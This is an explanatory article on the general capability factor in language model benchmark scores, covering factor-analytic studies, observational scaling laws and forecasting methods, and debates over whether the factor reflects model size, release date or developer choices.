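# The general capability factor in language models and its use in forecasting

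## What is a general capability factor, and how many factors did the first studies find?

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word. Researchers judge these models mainly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which each model gets a score, usually the percentage it solves. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, so a model that does well on mathematics problems usually does well on history questions and programming exercises too. The general capability factor is a single variable, computed from many benchmarks, that summarizes this tendency. All or nearly all of the benchmarks relate positively to it. The factor does not necessarily have a single cause. Models could show it because they have one underlying ability, because some are much larger than others, or because developers improve everything at the same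 time.

Researchers took the idea of a general capability factor from the study of human intelligence. Some use it to describe how the abilities of language models relate to one another, and others use it to forecast scores on new tasks or the performance of later models. Both uses rely on the same few statistical concepts.

### From a table of scores to a factor

A general capability factor is estimated from a table of scores, with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. The table below is an invented example, with scores in per cent.

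| Model | Mathematics | Reading | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 35 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 55 |
| D | 80 | 50 | 65 |

The correlation between two columns measures how closely they move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. For mathematics, the models' distances from the column average are −30, −10, 10 and 30. For reading, they are −10, −20, 20 and 10. Multiplying each model's two distances and adding the products gives 1,000. The squared distances add up to 2,000 for mathematics and 1,000 for reading. The correlation between mathematics and reading is therefore 1,000 divided by the square root of 2,000 × 1,000, or 0.71. Coding correlates at 0.99 with mathematics and at 0.80 with reading. All three correlations are positive, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold.

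The English psychologist Charles Spearman described a general factor in schoolchildren in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). At a village school, he compared three gradings of the children's intelligence with his own tests of how well they could detect small differences using each of three senses. All nine correlations were positive, with an average of 0.38 and a minimum of 0.25. At a preparatory school, marks in classics, French, English and mathematics correlated with one another at 0.71 on average, and with the ability to tell musical pitches apart at 0.57.

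Spearman then argued that measurement error had hidden the true strength of the link. Two noisy measures of the same thing never correlate perfectly, so he divided the 0.38 by a figure for how well the measures on each side agreed among themselves, and got a correlation of about 1. By this calculation, what the gradings of intelligence had in common was the same as what the sensory tests had in common. He attributed it to "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He also found that two Latin papers and two French papers correlated at only 0.86 after the same correction, so each pair also measured something specific to its language. Later psychologists found many more such clusters, and most now place a general factor at the top of a hierarchy, with narrower abilities beneath it.

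Principal component analysis condenses the hundreds of correlations among dozens of benchmarks. A principal component is a weighted sum of benchmark scores. The first component uses the weights that make this sum vary most across models, so it keeps as much of the difference between models as one weighted sum can. Each later component does the same for the remaining variation.

To see what these percentages mean, suppose k benchmarks all correlate with one another at r. If each is rescaled to have a variance (average squared distance from the mean) of 1, the total variance is k. By symmetry, the first component weights every benchmark equally, so its variance is 1 + (k−1)r and its share of the total is (1 + (k−1)r)/k. For four benchmarks that all correlate at 0.7, that share is (1 + 3 × 0.7)/4, or 77.5%, and the other three components account for 7.5% each. When the correlations differ, as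 they always do in real data, putting their average into the formula gives a minimum for the first component's share, because the first component's weights capture at least as much variance as equal weights would.

Factor analysis, which Spearman devised, assumes that test scores come from a few unobserved factors plus error specific to each test. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes this as x = Lf + e, where x is a model's scores, f is the factors, e is the error, and L is the loadings, which measure how strongly each factor is linked to each test. In the example of four benchmarks, a single factor with a loading of 0.84 on each would reproduce the correlations, because the correlation between two tests that share only that factor is the product of their loadings (0.84 × 0.84 ≈ 0.7). This factor accounts for 70% of the variance. The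 first principal component accounted for 77.5% of the variance in the same data because it also absorbs some of the test-specific error, so percentages from the two methods are not quite interchangeable.

An exploratory factor analysis estimates every loading from the data. In a confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher first decides which tests each factor may influence, then checks how closely the model reproduces the observed correlations.

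A capability score, the single number that a statistical model assigns to a language model, has no upper limit, unlike a percentage. The logistic curve, p = 1/(1 + e^−x), converts a score x into a proportion p. Scores of 0, 2 and 4 become 50%, 88% and 98%, so a two-point gain in score adds 38 percentage points in the middle of the curve but only 10 near the top. Forecasters often relate capability to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. A common rule of thumb estimates this as six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or word fragment, of training text. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

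### Ilić's single factor and its revision

*Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (David Ilić, 2023) found one dominant factor in two sets of test results. The first set covered all 1,232 models then on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking. Of the leaderboard's 60 subtests, 57 came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on school and professional subjects. Ilić dropped the subtests on which too many models were guessing and kept 22. The average correlation between them was 0.84. One factor accounted for 85% of the variance, and adding a second would have raised the total only to 87%. One factor also accounted for 85% of the variance among 88 models on ten subtests from GLUE, an older collection of language-understanding tasks.

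Ilić had expected a hierarchy of abilities like the one found in humans, with narrower abilities under the general one, but reported that the data contradicted this. One of his four criteria for the number of factors indicated two on the larger leaderboard. He rejected the second factor because it correlated at 0.8 with the first and the tests that loaded on it shared no theme.

The 85% figure only restates the average correlation, since by the formula above, an average of 0.84 across 22 tests already implies a first component of at least 85%. The correlation was so high partly because 19 of the 22 tests were MMLU subjects, all with the same format of four answer options. Ilić did show that factors from two separate random sets of subtests ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but he drew both sets from a pool that was 95% MMLU. This shows that the factor is stable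 within one exam, but not that it is stable across kinds of task. The GLUE result is better evidence because it involves other tests and another set of models. Ilić also didn't filter the leaderboard, where many entries were slightly retrained copies of a few base models such as Llama 2, so many of the rows in the table were not independent cases.

In the revised study, published in 2024, Ilić and the psychologist Gilles Gignac removed models that were not distinct enough from others, which left 591 of the 3,862 then on the leaderboard. They also replaced the long list of subtests with 12 tests, sorted in advance under four abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence: fluid reasoning, domain knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. The correlations between tests were again all positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 with a mean of 0.73.

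The planned model, with a general factor above the four abilities, failed. It produced negative error variances for two of the four. A variance cannot be negative, and such estimates are a common sign that a model does not suit its data. A single factor also fitted poorly. Its Tucker–Lewis index (TLI), a common measure of fit, was 0.814, below the 0.95 that Ilić and Gignac required. A model with two freely estimated factors, which correlated at 0.78, had a TLI of 0.870. Ilić and Gignac then built a model with a general factor behind all 12 tests and an additional factor for knowledge and reading. They also let three pairs of very similar tests share some error. This model fitted well on most measures, with a TLI of 0.977. The general factor had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Its highest loading, 0.96, was for a composite of statistics, algebra and econometrics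 questions.

The revision withdrew the claim that one factor is enough, though it kept a large general factor. The fall from 85% to 65.6% looks bigger than it is. A mean correlation of 0.73 across 12 tests implies a first component of at least 75%, and part of the gap between that and 65.6% is variance that the final model assigns to the knowledge and reading factor. A more serious problem is that the final model was chosen after three others had failed on the same data, so its good fit is only weak evidence for it.

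Nine of the twelve tests still came from MMLU, and three of them used its elementary mathematics questions. Ilić and Gignac conceded that this narrow selection, which had nothing on spatial ability, short-term memory or processing speed, may have inflated the general factor. They replied that correlations average only 0.55 to 0.60 in people, even among the purely verbal parts of the Wechsler intelligence scales, well under the 0.73 for language models. Test length explains some of the difference, since long tests contain less random error and language models do not tire. On the six shortest tests the mean correlation fell to 0.63, still above the usual human figure. The reply is reasonable, but it leaves open what would happen with tests from many different sources. Ilić and Gignac also would not say whether their factor represents general intelligence or general achievement.

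### Three factors in HELM

Burnell, Hao, Conway and Hernández-Orallo had already published a quite different answer in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (June 2023). They analysed 29 models, with 0.4 to 530 billion parameters, on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad collection of tests from Stanford University. The tasks included question answering, mathematics, summarising news articles, classifying film reviews and next-word prediction. Correlations between tasks averaged 0.56, and a few were negative. Similar tasks often had correlations close to 1, such as 0.96 for two sets of mathematics problems.

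A procedure that balances goodness of fit against simplicity favoured three factors. Burnell and colleagues named them comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, and reported shares of the variance of 33%, 31% and 17%, or 82% in total before rounding. The paper's numbering assigns 31% to language modelling and 17% to reasoning, but the loadings suggest that these two figures are swapped. Only four of the 27 tasks load heavily on language modelling, too few to account for 31% of the total variance, and the squared loadings add up to about 15% for language modelling and 27% for reasoning.

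The fit was weak, with a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.70, where 1 is perfect and Kearns gives 0.90 as the conventional minimum. Burnell and colleagues attributed this to the small sample and repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that handles small samples better and determines the number of factors itself. This method also found three factors and grouped the tasks in much the same way, except that one set of law-school admission questions did not belong to any of them. The second analysis used the same 29 language models, so it is a check on the method rather than a replication.

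What makes the three factors interesting is that they related differently to how developers had built the models:

| | Comprehension | Language modelling | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with model size (logarithm) | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with instruction tuning | 0.23 | −0.50 | 0.44 |

Instruction tuning, which further trains a model to follow requests and answer questions, was associated with better reasoning and worse next-word prediction. Its association with comprehension was too weak to distinguish from zero. Burnell and colleagues concluded that a change that improves one ability might impair another, which no single score could show. The differences in the first row are less certain because their margins of error overlap widely.

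There is reason for caution about the second row too, because a handful of models from one developer accounts for much of the contrast and for a good part of the reasoning factor itself. Only eight of the 29 models were instruction-tuned, and five of those belonged to OpenAI's InstructGPT series. The two largest InstructGPT models scored 3.6 and 3.1 on reasoning, while the next best model scored 1.0 and most of the rest fell below zero. The smallest InstructGPT model had by far the lowest language modelling score, at −4.0, although the two largest were above average.

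### One factor or three?

The two results partly describe the same pattern at different levels. Burnell and colleagues did not report a first principal component, but the mean correlation of 0.56 between their 27 HELM tasks implies that it would explain at least (1 + 26 × 0.56)/27, or about 58%, of the variance. Their three factors also correlate with one another, at 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning, 0.43 for comprehension and language modelling, and 0.22 for language modelling and reasoning. By the same formula, a common component would explain at least 59% of the variance in the factors. Psychologists describe the same layered structure in people, and the 2024 model of Ilić and Gignac, which has a general factor and a narrower one beside it, is similar.

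Some of the disagreement is real, though. With only 29 models, the correlation of 0.22 between language modelling and reasoning is compatible with no relation. Ilić could not have found a language modelling factor in either version of his study, because neither leaderboard included raw next-word prediction. The researchers also differed over when to count a second factor. Ilić discarded one that correlated at 0.8 with the first, whereas the factors in HELM were much less correlated.

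Both studies are now dated. The strongest reasoner in HELM was from November 2022, and the average model in the 2024 sample solved 18% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Leading models now solve nearly all of them. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, March 2026) used harder tests. It analyzed 156 models on ten benchmarks, with data from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The benchmarks covered graduate-level science, competition mathematics, programming, long documents and the use of software tools. An exploratory analysis supported one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Every loading was high, from 0.768 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, to 0.943 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate science questions.

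The table below compares the studies on a common basis. Its last column shows the result of applying the formula to each study's mean correlation. For the 2026 study, that mean has to be calculated from the loadings.

| Study | Models | Tests | Mean correlation | Reported result | First component, calculated minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | three factors, 82% together | 58% |
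| Ilić, 2023 | 1,232 | 22 | 0.84 | one factor, 85% | 85% |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | general factor, 65.6%, plus knowledge and reading | 75% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues, 2026 | 156 | 10 | about 0.75 | one factor, 75% | 77% |

The 2026 result resembles the older percentages, but it matters more than that similarity might suggest because it does not depend on MMLU. Only one of its ten benchmarks, the harder MMLU-Pro, descends from that exam, and the tests come from many different makers. The study with the most varied tasks has the lowest figure in the last column, which fits the suspicion that a narrow selection of tasks raises the share. That comparison is only suggestive because it rests on so few models.

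Small samples can also give very high shares. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that, for 19 models on five benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance and the second 7%. But when the study added MMLU-Pro, the correlation between that benchmark and HumanEval, a programming test, was only 0.04. Haznitrama and colleagues found a similarly weak correlation, 0.09, between ten models' scores on visual puzzles adapted from human intelligence tests and their average scores on standard benchmarks. Including more tests like these puzzles would have produced a weaker general factor.

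## How do observational scaling laws predict one benchmark from others?

If benchmark scores rise and fall together, a model's scores on common benchmarks should help predict its performance on a task it hasn't been tested on. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) turned this idea into a forecasting method in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They call the method's formulas observational scaling laws because they fit them to existing models instead of training new ones.

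An ordinary scaling law relates a model's performance to its training compute. For benchmarks, researchers often fit a straight line between the logarithm of compute and the logit of the score. The logit, the inverse of the logistic curve, converts a percentage into a number with no upper or lower limit. Such a line is reliable only within one model family, which is a set of models of different sizes that a developer builds in much the same way. Meta's Llama 2 family, for example, has versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Few researchers can afford to train their own family, and published families usually have only three to five sizes. Ruan and colleagues found that a line through one family typically needs at least five models and can fail even then. They tested the Qwen1.5 and OPT families on two tasks each, and the line for each family predicted one task accurately and the other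 poorly.

Pooling the families would provide more models, but the same amount of compute produces different results in different families. Meta's OPT 66B and Google's Gemma 2B each took about 7 × 10²² FLOP to train. OPT scored 27% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while Gemma scored 42%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations, OPT led 76% to 72%. So which recipe is better depends on the task.

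### From benchmarks to capabilities to a new task

Ruan and colleagues dealt with this by placing a few capabilities between compute and scores. They assumed that a model's score B on any benchmark is, apart from a constant, a weighted sum of those capabilities:

B ≈ γ₁S₁ + γ₂S₂ + γ₃S₃

The capabilities S₁, S₂ and S₃ differ between models, and the weights γ between benchmarks. In practice the capabilities are principal components of the benchmark scores, so anyone with those scores can calculate them directly.

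The data covered 77 base models (models without instruction tuning) from 21 families. The eight benchmarks tested general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and performance in several languages. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. Ruan and colleagues call the first component, a weighted average of all eight benchmarks, general capability. The second emphasizes mathematics and programming, and the third mostly programming. These percentages are not strictly comparable with those from the earlier factor studies, because Ruan and colleagues did not rescale the benchmarks to equal variance, so benchmarks with a wider spread of scores counted for more.

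Within a family, each capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute C:

S ≈ θ log C + ν

The slope θ and the starting level ν differ between families, since some training recipes produce more capability from the same compute. For the first component, this line explained more than 90% of the variation within each family that Ruan and colleagues could check. It fit the other two components less closely.

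The last step links the capabilities to the score p on a new task:

logit(p) ≈ β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

The weights β and the constant α depend on the task but not on the model family. This solves the shortage of models because every model run on the new task helps to estimate the same four numbers, whichever company built it.

The predictions use all three components. Ruan and colleagues compared versions with one to four components and found that three gave the most reliable predictions across tasks. The fitted formulas suggest why. For unscrambling words, the weights are 6.74 on the general component and −3.22 and −1.37 on the other two, so the general component matters most. For three-digit subtraction, the weights are 5.98, 8.74 and 39.55. The last weight is so large partly because models differ little on the third component, but it still means that two models with the same general capability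 can have very different predicted scores in subtraction. The method's success is therefore not evidence that one general factor is enough.

### Llama-2-equivalent compute

A weighted sum of components has no natural unit, so Ruan and colleagues convert it into compute. They ask how much compute a Llama 2 model would have needed to do equally well on the task. Suppose, as an invented example, that the Llama 2 models follow this line on some task:

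logit(p) = 2(log₁₀ C − 23)

If the three capabilities of a model from another family give it a logit of 1, its predicted score is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. Setting 2(log₁₀ C − 23) equal to 1 gives log₁₀ C = 23.5, so the model matches a hypothetical Llama 2 model trained on about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Llama 2 7B used 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and would score 46% on this line, while Llama 2 70B used ten times as much and would score 86%. The model's Llama 2 equivalent can differ on another task because the weights β change with the task.

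The slope of the line determines how suddenly a task becomes solvable. Going from 10% to 90% takes a rise of about 4.4 in the logit. For unscrambling words, the fitted slope is 2.00, so this rise requires about 160 times as much compute. For three-digit subtraction, the slope is 5.50, so it requires about six times as much. In a family of four or five models spread over several powers of ten in compute, the subtraction curve looks like a jump.

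### Tests on stronger models

Ruan and colleagues backtested the formulas by fitting them to weaker models and predicting the scores of stronger ones. They usually split the models at the compute of Llama 2 7B, which left 47 for fitting and 30 for testing.

Ruan and colleagues began with tasks that other researchers had called "emergent", meaning that small models fail at them, larger models suddenly succeed, and the jump can't be predicted from the small models' scores. The tasks were word unscrambling, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. On the two arithmetic tasks, so many of the weaker models already scored near 100% that the prediction would have been trivial. They therefore lowered the dividing line to a quarter of its usual value and removed GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, from the benchmarks used as predictors.

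The predicted curves closely matched the stronger models' scores on all four tasks, even though the models used for fitting performed poorly. Predictions from compute alone had a much higher mean squared error (the average squared gap between predicted and actual scores). The choice of dividing line does not explain the difference. Ruan and colleagues moved it to shrink the test set from 60% of the models to 5%, and in seven of eight comparisons, predictions from the three components had much lower error overall than those from either compute or model size. Predictions were less accurate for the task of converting text into the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the method predicted an upturn but not its exact course. Ruan and colleagues suggest that none of their benchmarks covers the skills this task needs.

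The test on agents is more striking but is much weaker evidence. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by using software. Ruan and colleagues took two collections of such tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, and held out the top 10% of models on each. These were OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 on AgentBench, and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The formulas, fitted to models that did much worse, predicted the held-out scores accurately. They gave the most weight to HumanEval, a programming benchmark. The predictions couldn't be compared with ones based on training compute, because the companies had not published those figures. One or two correct predictions could also be luck. When Ruan and colleagues held out 20% of the models on AgentBench instead, the predictions were somewhat too low.

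Observational scaling laws can also predict how much a model will gain from chain-of-thought prompting, where the prompt contains worked examples and the model writes out its reasoning before answering. One curve is fitted to GSM8K scores without the technique and another to scores with it, and the gap between them is the predicted gain. Entering the compute of Llama 2 7B into the published formulas gives 6% without chain-of-thought and 17% with it. Llama 2 70B gets 17% and 61%, so the predicted gain grows from about 10 percentage points to 44. Sampling five chains of reasoning and taking the most common answer adds about 1 more point for the smaller model and 5 for the larger. The curves matched the stronger models well, and compute was a less reliable predictor.

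However, compute also gave reasonable predictions on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, perhaps because averaging over many tasks cancels out some of the noise. It still failed for Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained on synthetic text and do far better than expected from their compute.

In the most convincing test, Ruan and colleagues could not adjust their formulas after seeing the results. They published the fitted formulas in May 2024 and, at the start of September, applied them to 20 models from eight families that had come out in the meantime, including Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions for the four "emergent" tasks were accurate. Those for GSM8K were reasonable with chain-of-thought and, in the paper's words, "a bit off" without it, though still better than predictions from compute. They also reported good results on three harder benchmarks,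 but they fitted those formulas later and left out benchmarks on which existing models scored too low to be informative.

### What the method cannot predict

In all of these tests, the stronger models' scores on the common benchmarks were inputs. Someone had to train Llama 3.1 405B and run it on those benchmarks before the formulas could predict anything about it. The method therefore predicts an existing model's performance on one task from its performance on others, and doesn't forecast future models. In principle, combining the last two formulas would predict an untrained model's performance from its planned compute. But that requires θ and ν for the model's family, and estimating them takes several models from that family, which was the original problem. Forecasts of future models need other information, such as release dates.

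Predicting performance on one task from results on others is still useful to someone who has designed a new benchmark or prompting technique and wants to know whether it will matter for stronger models. It can also require testing only a few models. Ruan and colleagues showed that predictions of the chain-of-thought results based on 12 well-chosen models were about as accurate as those based on all 47. Predictions based on randomly chosen models were much worse, even when more models were used.

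The age of the data is a bigger concern. The newest models date from the summer of 2024, before the spread of reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering. Ruan and colleagues tested only simple forms of prompting and left methods that use more computation at the time of answering to future work. Several of their benchmarks are also saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the ceiling for the benchmark to separate them. HellaSwag was already saturating for the large models of 2024, and GSM8K has since followed. Capabilities calculated from these eight benchmarks would hardly distinguish today's best models. The method also doesn't adjust scores for the possibility that a model saw some of the questions during training.

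*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found a similar structure in more recent data. It assembled public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, and two dimensions were enough to describe the table approximately. Most of the table was empty, though, and the existing scores were mainly for popular models on popular benchmarks. The scores also came from different testers, who may allow a model different amounts of reasoning. Different testing software alone can shift a score by more than 5 percentage points, which limits how precise any prediction from such a table can be.

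### Predicting models before anyone trains them

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, changed the method so that it could predict the scores of a larger model that does not exist yet. They assumed that each model family has its own starting level for each skill, but that skills grow with size and training data at the same rate in every family. One evaluated model is then enough to estimate a family's starting levels, and the shared rates are used to predict the scores of its larger models.

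Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, kept this structure and added a full statistical model. They treat each family's starting levels as random draws from a common distribution. They let the skills correlate, whereas principal components are uncorrelated by construction. They tie each skill to one "anchor" benchmark that measures only that skill, so that its meaning is clear. They also model how far scores scatter around the prediction, which lets them predict a range of scores and not just a single number.

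Cai and colleagues used data on 285 models from 170 families across 12 benchmarks. A criterion that balances fit against complexity improved sharply up to three skills and levelled off after four. Six skills scored best by a small margin, but three of the six were highly correlated, so they chose four: mathematics, instruction following, common sense and logical reasoning. These four still overlap a good deal, with logical reasoning correlating at more than 0.5 with both mathematics and common sense in the families' starting levels.

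The skills also grew differently, with mathematics depending more on the amount of training text and common sense more on the number of parameters. Ruan and colleagues' formulas cannot represent this difference because they combine text and parameters into a single figure for compute.

To test the ranges, Cai and colleagues held out models such as Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2 72B while keeping smaller versions in the data. Nearly all of the 95% ranges contained the actual score. This is less impressive on GPQA, the graduate science questions, and on MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form, because the ranges there were wide. A separate comparison of single-number predictions gave these average errors:

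| Method | Average error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Compute only | 14.2 |
| Size and training data, no family information | 11.0 |
| Cai and colleagues, four skills | 7.1 |
| Maia Polo and colleagues, best version | 5.9 |
| Compute plus a starting level for each family | 4.8 |

Knowing a model's family made the largest difference. The most accurate method was one of the simplest. It treats every benchmark separately, with no shared skills. Its lead over the best version from Maia Polo and colleagues is within the margin of error, but its lead over the four-skill model is probably real. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their model does slightly worse and defend it as easier to interpret. At least in this test, using the correlations between benchmarks did not improve the predictions.

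The comparison did not include Ruan and colleagues' method, which has the advantage of using the target model's other scores. Cai and colleagues criticize that method for fitting a separate coefficient for each pair of model family and benchmark, which they say leads to poor predictions. This criticism fits ordinary scaling laws better than observational ones, in which all families share the same task weights. Kearns compared Ruan and colleagues' method directly with a model that separates size from capability, and the latter predicted unseen benchmarks more accurately.

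## Does the common factor show a single underlying ability?

Strong statistical evidence shows that benchmark scores correlate and that one factor summarizes much of the correlation. That language models have a single underlying ability that makes their scores rise and fall together is a further, causal claim. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, compared how 15 benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI described this as "pointing to a common factor driving AI capabilities", but the correlations do not show that a common factor drives those capabilities.

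Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether a common factor shows a single underlying ability. David Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* uses the terms psychometric g for the statistical pattern and psychological g for its supposed cause. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the pattern can exist without that cause. In his sampling theory, the mind has many small, independent elements, and each test draws on a different sample of them. Two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

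Suppose there are 100 elements and each test score is the sum of 70 of them, chosen at random. Two such tests share about 49 elements, so their scores correlate at 49/70, or 0.7. With four tests, the first principal component explains about 77.5% of the variance, as in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.7, even though none of the elements is a general ability. For a language model, the elements might be thousands of separately learned facts and procedures, many of them useful on several benchmarks.

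For some purposes, the cause of the common factor doesn't matter. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define generality as a model's expected performance across a range of tasks, which doesn't require assuming a hidden property behind it. They also argue, less convincingly, that evaluators should give up the idea of an underlying intelligence. They imagine engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo, and conclude that no single "athletic intelligence" could serve all three sports. But they assume that the sports make incompatible demands, so the example can't show whether language tasks do.

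The cause of the common factor matters to forecasters. Progress on tested tasks should carry over to untested ones if one ability lies behind all the scores, but it may not if developers improve many abilities separately.

### Model size

Larger models do better on almost everything, so the common factor might mostly measure size. Kearns tested this on 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them. The average correlation between pairs of subtasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a curve predicting each subtask's score from the number of parameters, and correlated what the curves left unexplained. The average fell to 0.48, and a few pairs became slightly negatively correlated.

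Three quarters of the average correlation therefore remained. Some of that may still reflect scale, because parameter count does not measure how much text a developer used for training. Some may also come from the leaderboard's many near-copies of the same base models, which Kearns did not remove.

Kearns then compared several factor analyses of the same scores. In some, he converted the scores with a logit that also allows for guessing, and in some he let model size influence the factors. The table shows how much of the subtasks' shared variance each of the two largest factors explains.

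| Version | Largest factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, size left out | 72% | 16% |
| Logit scores, size left out | 41% | 37% |
| Logit scores, size included | 41% | 36% |

In both logit versions, a third factor has a share of 14%. Kearns compares the first row with the last and concludes that the dominant factor was a stand-in for size. The middle row undermines this conclusion, because converting the scores to logits breaks up the dominant factor in almost the same way without using any information about size.

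There may still be a general factor despite the split. All three factors in the last version rise with model size, which explains between 38% and 55% of the variation in each. Even if size were the only link between them, they would correlate at roughly 0.4 to 0.5. As with the three factors in HELM, those correlations would suggest that the factors have something in common.

A prediction test gives clearer evidence that the common factor is more than size. Kearns hid one subtask at a time, estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18, and predicted the hidden scores of the strongest fifth of models. Predictions from size alone had an average squared error of 3.561 on the logit scale, compared with 1.156 for the version that includes size and 1.473 for principal components, the method behind observational scaling laws. Size alone was worse than both on every subtask, so scores on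 other tasks evidently contain a lot of information that parameter count does not. The difference between the version that includes size and principal components is not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it comes from a single subtask. Ilić and Gignac similarly found that size explained only 25% of the variation in their general factor.

Even a perfect correlation between the common factor and model size would not show whether a single ability causes the factor. Extra parameters could strengthen one ability that every benchmark requires, or hundreds of separate abilities at once. Statistically removing the effect of size would remove the shared improvement in either case. Kearns says his models do not support causal conclusions.

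### Release date

Newer models also tend to score higher than older ones on everything, and this alone can produce a very strong common factor. For example, two unrelated skills might both have an average score of 20 in an older generation of models and 80 in a newer generation of the same size. Within each generation, scores on each skill have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 10, and scores on the two skills are uncorrelated.

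Pooling the two generations gives an overall average of 50, with each generation's average 30 points away. This adds 30², or 900, to the variance of each skill, on top of the 10², or 100, within generations. It also adds 900 to the covariance between any two skills (the average product of a model's distances from the mean on each), which was zero within each generation. The correlation is therefore 900/1,000, or 0.9. For five skills that are unrelated within each generation but differ this much between generations, the first component would explain 92% of the variance.

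Epoch AI warns that including models from many different years raises the correlations it finds between benchmarks. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Benchmarks that cover only a year or so of releases are more likely to rank models differently.

Krakauer measured the effect on 19 models with scores on five benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval, GPQA Diamond and MATH, a set of competition problems. A straight-line trend over time explained between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variation in scores. After Krakauer subtracted these trends, all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive and averaged 0.71. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%.

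Release date inflates the common factor but does not account for most of it, at least in this small sample. The remaining 77% still includes the effect of size, because developers often release a large model and a small one on the same day. Kearns adjusted for size and Krakauer for date, so neither result shows how much correlation would remain after adjusting for both.

Krakauer also reports that the general factor grew stronger and then weakened. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The 64% figure is based on four models. When scores on four benchmarks were randomly shuffled among seven models, the first component explained 64% or more of the variance in one trial out of 20, and this would happen more often with only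 four models. The fall to 64% is therefore not evidence of a change.

A comparison of two groups of seven models from before September 2024 shows a smaller decline, from 92% to 77% on all five benchmarks. Krakauer attributes it to developers starting to specialize. Saturation is another possible reason. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two groups, and as scores approach the maximum, the real differences between models shrink while random error does not.

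Krakauer also argues that specialization lies beneath the general factor. After he removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which he reads as a trade-off between skills. But most of this negative correlation is a mathematical result of removing the component. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average from its scores. The remainders must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on others. With five benchmarks of equal variance, the average correlation has to be −1/4. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. MATH still correlated with GPQA Diamond at 0.59, and GSM8K with HumanEval at 0.53, which suggests narrower groups of related skills.

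### Developers' choices

Models may be good at many things because their developers work on many things. Greg Burnham explored this possibility in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), using the benchmark scores used to calculate the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's overall capability score. He kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled in missing scores using those of the five most similar models.

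The first component explained about half the variance. Its largest weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.19 to 0.30. Burnham then compared the components with those from random data of the same shape. Of the components after the first, only the second was even borderline distinguishable from noise. It had positive weights on agent tasks such as operating a computer, and negative weights on video, visual physics puzzles and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, so Burnham named it "Claudiness".

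*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* found something similar in a larger table, where four of the five highest models on the second factor were also versions of Claude. High scores on that factor again go with relatively weak results in competition mathematics, but they also go with relatively weak results on tests in which an agent searches the web, and with relatively strong results on coding and long documents. Both analyses suggest that a model's developer influences its pattern of scores, but they differ on which benchmarks distinguish Claude models.

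Burnham describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities, and improving each takes entirely separate work. Developers do all of this work because customers want all the abilities.

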